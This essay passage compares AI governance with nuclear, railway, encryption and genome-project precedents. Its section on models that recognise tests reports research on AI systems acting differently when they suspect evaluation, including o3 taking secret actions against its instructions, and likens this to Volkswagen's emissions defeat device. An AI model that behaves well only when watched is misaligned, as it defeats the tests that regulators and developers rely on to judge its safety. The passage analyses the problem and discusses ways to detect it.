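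AI Frontiers doubts that controlling a few companies would achieve much. Free models that lag somewhat behind the best may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given performance falls 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in roughly two and a quarter years (2.8^2.24 ≈ 10). Copying the leader's methods would make this quicker.

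Rules for the largest developers therefore can't keep a dangerous ability rare for long. But because new abilities usually appear in the largest models first, these rules can reveal a dangerous one early and give other people time to prepare. AI Frontiers similarly argues that export controls provide time before competitors catch up. People can fix a lot of software in two years, but only if they know what needs fixing.

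### Who decides to release a model?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release because it was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), the model turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while the company's previous best model had produced two. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares this with February 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to write fake news. OpenAI released the full version nine months later.

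Both decisions were cautious, but it was the companies that made them. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of frontier companies with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. She thinks the comparison is useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

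She also says the comparison is limited because a nuclear launch kills people directly and within half an hour, whereas a model does harm later, when other people misuse it on a large scale. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay by two nuclear policy researchers, Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a powerful general tool.

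The delay between release and harm makes some AI releases less dangerous than a nuclear launch. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and withdraw it, but it can't take back weights it has published. A rule requiring someone outside the company to approve a release would therefore matter most for publishing the weights of a very capable model. It would do nothing about dangers that arise while the company is still testing the model.

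Gibbons also objects to American officials describing AI as a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". But the wartime government owned the laboratories and employed or hired everyone in them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material, as Vermeer recounts, and restricted what Americans could tell foreigners about atomic energy. By contrast, AI companies own their models and must satisfy customers and shareholders.

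The economic historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks the most important difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is financial. He repeats a colleague's observation that ending the project would not have caused a stock market crash. A president who stopped frontier AI might cause one, so the government has a financial reason to let the companies continue.

Safety is another difference that Gibbons considers neglected. Nuclear safety largely means controlling a physical process that engineers understand. Since 1968, for example, American warhead designers have had to keep the chance of a nuclear explosion in a fire or a crash below one in a million. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for an AI model, because nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong.

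Private ownership is a weaker objection to the railway comparison, since British railways were private too. At the height of the railway boom in 1847, railway construction took about 7 per cent of national income, and many members of Parliament were railway directors. Parliament still appointed inspectors and eventually made the companies buy better brakes. This fits LaRoche and Panda's view in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governments should learn to govern AI at home before aiming for international agreements.

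The railway precedent is less useful for governing the AI models that companies sell. The Board of Trade could keep trains off a new line until the company made it safe, and the line stayed in one place. AI models are stored as files, which are much harder to contain. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, points out that export controls on software and data have worked far less well than controls on physical goods.

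### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a railway brake, some AI models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, and they have become good at recognising tests.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The models were shown 1,000 prompts and conversation records and asked which kind each was. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. In 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in 96 per cent of cases. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026), Anthropic found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models,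 which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

There is evidence that models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, though suspicion does not always change what they do. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained the model o3 not to take secret actions against its instructions. Such actions fell from 13 per cent of test cases to 0.4 per cent, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered its written reasoning to remove this idea, it took more secret actions, so part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

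An example shows how much this weakens a test. Suppose one model in ten would act dangerously in real use. The test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models that don't realise they are being tested, and it passes every safe model. A dangerous model that does realise it is being tested behaves well until the test ends, so it passes too.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance that the test catches it | Chance that a model is dangerous after passing |
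|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 1.1% |
| Half the time | 45% | 5.8% |
| 96% of the time | 3.6% | 9.7% |

Before the test, the chance that the model was dangerous was 10 per cent. A pass reduces that chance to about 1 per cent if the model never recognises the test, but barely changes it if the model nearly always does. The numbers other than 96 per cent are invented, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything.

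The example also assumes that a model can tell real work from a test. If it suspected a test just as often in real work, it would behave well there too, and the test would again be a good guide. Inspectors therefore need to compare how often a model suspects a test in each setting, which they can't do by counting its suspicions in tests alone.

### Has anyone inspected something like this before?

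Governments and companies have often deceived inspectors. In 1998 Indian officials hid their preparations for nuclear tests by working mostly at night and at times when American satellites were not overhead, and the tests took Washington by surprise. The deception came from the officials rather than from the bombs themselves.

The closest precedent is probably Volkswagen, which installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to detect official emissions tests. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. It limited the car's pollution during a test and mostly stopped doing so on the road. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements taken with portable instruments while driving two of the company's cars on ordinary roads. One emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.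 Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and two years later the European Union began requiring road tests for new types of car.

Regulators solved much of the problem by measuring how the cars performed in ordinary use. AI evaluators can similarly examine records of real work, with customers' private details removed, or build tests out of real jobs. They can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with this recognition, and some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. Researchers can't yet be sure, though, that they have found all the relevant patterns.

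Two things make the AI problem harder. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, so investigators could find documents and prosecute people. A model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, so there would be no incriminating memo. Watching a model in ordinary use also works best for faults that show up often, like a car's pollution on every journey, but a model might do something catastrophic only once, when it has the opportunity.

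No earlier institution had to deal with a machine that helps design its successor, either. AI models now write much of the code for new models and grade some of their tests, so a fault in one could weaken the checks on the next. The 1840 railway Act barred recent railway directors and officers from serving as inspectors. A similar rule for AI could require a company to have its new models judged partly by people and by models from other developers, not only by the model that helped build them.

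### A danger without a Hiroshima

Photographs of Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb did to a city, whereas people who warn about AI have had to rely mostly on argument. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that leading researchers put the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and that Elon Musk thought AI posed a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Vermeer (2024) found that accounts of an AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of accounts of nuclear war. He doubted that governments would reach a strong agreement about a danger they could describe only vaguely.

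Some AI dangers are less vague now. Anthropic counted the attacks that Mythos Preview could make on a browser, and investigators reconstructed what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. These cases give governments good reason to act on hacking, but they aren't evidence that people could permanently lose control of an AI system, which is the danger that proposals to ban or pause the most advanced models are meant to prevent.

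Historians partly answer this by arguing that Hiroshima had less influence on nuclear controls than people think. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, considers it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings persuaded leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Several important figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not prevent it. No international nuclear authority existed until more than a decade after the war. When President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he wanted to share civilian technology and limit the bomb, but also to claim leadership for the United States and draw attention away from its weapons.

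Röhrlich also argues that nuclear technology, like AI, has no natural line between safe and dangerous uses. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons began because governments disagreed about where the line was. They settled the question through years of legal, technical and political argument, and adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

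The line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology has moved, and even explosions once counted as peaceful. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred for civilian purposes, such as making reservoirs and putting out gas fires. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without the bomb a share in the benefits of "peaceful" explosions. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Other suppliers responded by tightening their export rules, and the 1996 test ban treaty prohibited all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose.

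Numbers that looked technical were often partly political. The boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is 20 per cent, though making a bomb gets easier gradually as enrichment rises. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a full test ban differed only on the number of inspections a year. The Americans had once asked for 20. Physicists could estimate how many small earthquakes might look like explosions, but physics couldn't determine how much uncertainty a government should accept.

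Governments can therefore agree on a limit for AI training or a list of forbidden uses even if AI has no obvious natural boundary. But Röhrlich's history is only a partial answer to the objection. American and Soviet diplomats argued about where to draw the line, but they agreed that nuclear war would be terrible, whereas governments don't yet agree that AI could do anything as bad.

People might not need a disaster to convince them that AI is dangerous. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, compares the danger from AI with nuclear winter rather than with a nuclear attack. Nuclear winter is the cold and hunger that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. Many people took it seriously after scientists calculated the effect in 1983, even though nobody has observed it and researchers still argue about how severe it would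 be. The article also warns that treating AI like a sudden attack could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

### The choice of precedent

People have compared AI with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and, as Gibbons notes, at least fifty other things. The nuclear comparison has become the most popular, perhaps partly because nuclear policy has many researchers and institutes able to write about it. For example, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2026) published the findings of a workshop on what the nuclear age could teach about AI, including background papers by two nuclear specialists, but no one seems to have held a similar workshop for historians of railway signalling.

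The choice matters because different precedents lead to different policies. Vermeer asked what kind of AI each of his four precedents would suit.

| Precedent | When it would suit AI | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | AI is very dangerous, expensive to build, and depends on equipment that governments can monitor | Create an international body, perhaps an "IAEA for AI", that also shares the benefits |
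| The internet | AI poses little danger | Pay for some research and leave most standards to private groups |
| Genetic engineering | AI is dangerous but cheap to build | Work with trusted scientific bodies to agree on limits |
| Encryption | A warning for the same case, if governments rely on strict controls | Avoid setting security against business |

The encryption case deserves more attention because people can copy encryption, just as they can copy a model's weights. Until the 1970s only governments had much use for strong codes. When academics invented better ones, the US National Security Agency tried to stop the funding of their research and then used arms export rules against them. For years American companies could not sell strong encryption abroad without special permission. Determined foreign users got it anyway, while American companies lost sales. Some products included a deliberately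 weak "export" version, and engineers were still finding security holes caused by this decades later. The government largely gave up the controls around 2000.

The lesson from genetic engineering also depends on the period considered. The precautions that scientists agreed at Asilomar in 1975 worked well, partly because the researchers were few and shared a view of the danger. Scientists later called for a halt to editing the genes of human embryos for pregnancy, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. Vermeer concludes that a halt to AI research would probably fail without agreement on the risks, and points out that many signatories of a 2023 call for one ignored it.

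Coral, in *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, considers nuclear weapons a counterproductive precedent and proposes the Human Genome Project instead. That public effort, led by the United States, read nearly all of human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its laboratories agreed in 1996 to publish new sequences within about a day. The American programme also spent 3 to 5 per cent of its budget studying ethical, legal and social questions.

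This is a good model for ensuring that the public benefits from AI. It could justify public computing centres, shared medical data and more money for research on social effects. It offers little help in stopping a dangerous system, because the project's aim was to spread its results as widely as possible. Publishing a DNA sequence within a day helped other scientists, but publishing the weights of Mythos Preview as quickly would have helped anyone who wanted to attack a browser. Coral's precedent and the nuclear one therefore apply mostly to different problems.

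Even people who agree on the nuclear precedent may have different institutions in mind. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that people working on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's compliance. Panda and McKeon add that technology has limited thorough checks, but that the main obstacles have been political. Anyone who copies only the inspection equipment may therefore overlook the harder political problem.

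### Only one nuclear age

The precedents people choose also tend to have reassuring endings. Tooze gives the example of the nuclear arms race, which people remember as something governments managed. He worries that such stories hide how new the present situation is.

People who helped to design an arms control system have reasons to believe that it kept the peace. They may be right, but their involvement is a reason to look for other evidence. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) discusses the historian Benjamin Wilson's new book of the same name about Cold War arms control experts. According to Wilson, some of them advised the government, campaigned publicly for arms control and worked privately for weapons makers, and they gained money and influence from all this.

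Such evidence is scarce, because the nuclear age has happened only once. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had the bomb since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. If the risk of one had been 1 per cent every year, they would have had a 46 per cent chance of getting through those 77 years (0.99^77). Even at 3 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 10 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the peace so far whether the treaties made nuclear war very unlikely or people were fairly lucky. A nuclear war would also have left far fewer people to study what went wrong.

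The problem is smaller for institutions that dealt with frequent, limited accidents. British trains crashed many times before and after 1889, with and without automatic brakes, so historians could check whether one kind of crash disappeared once companies had fitted the brakes. Rules for everyday AI failures could build up a similar record within a few years, but rules against an AI catastrophe could not, because such an event might happen only once.
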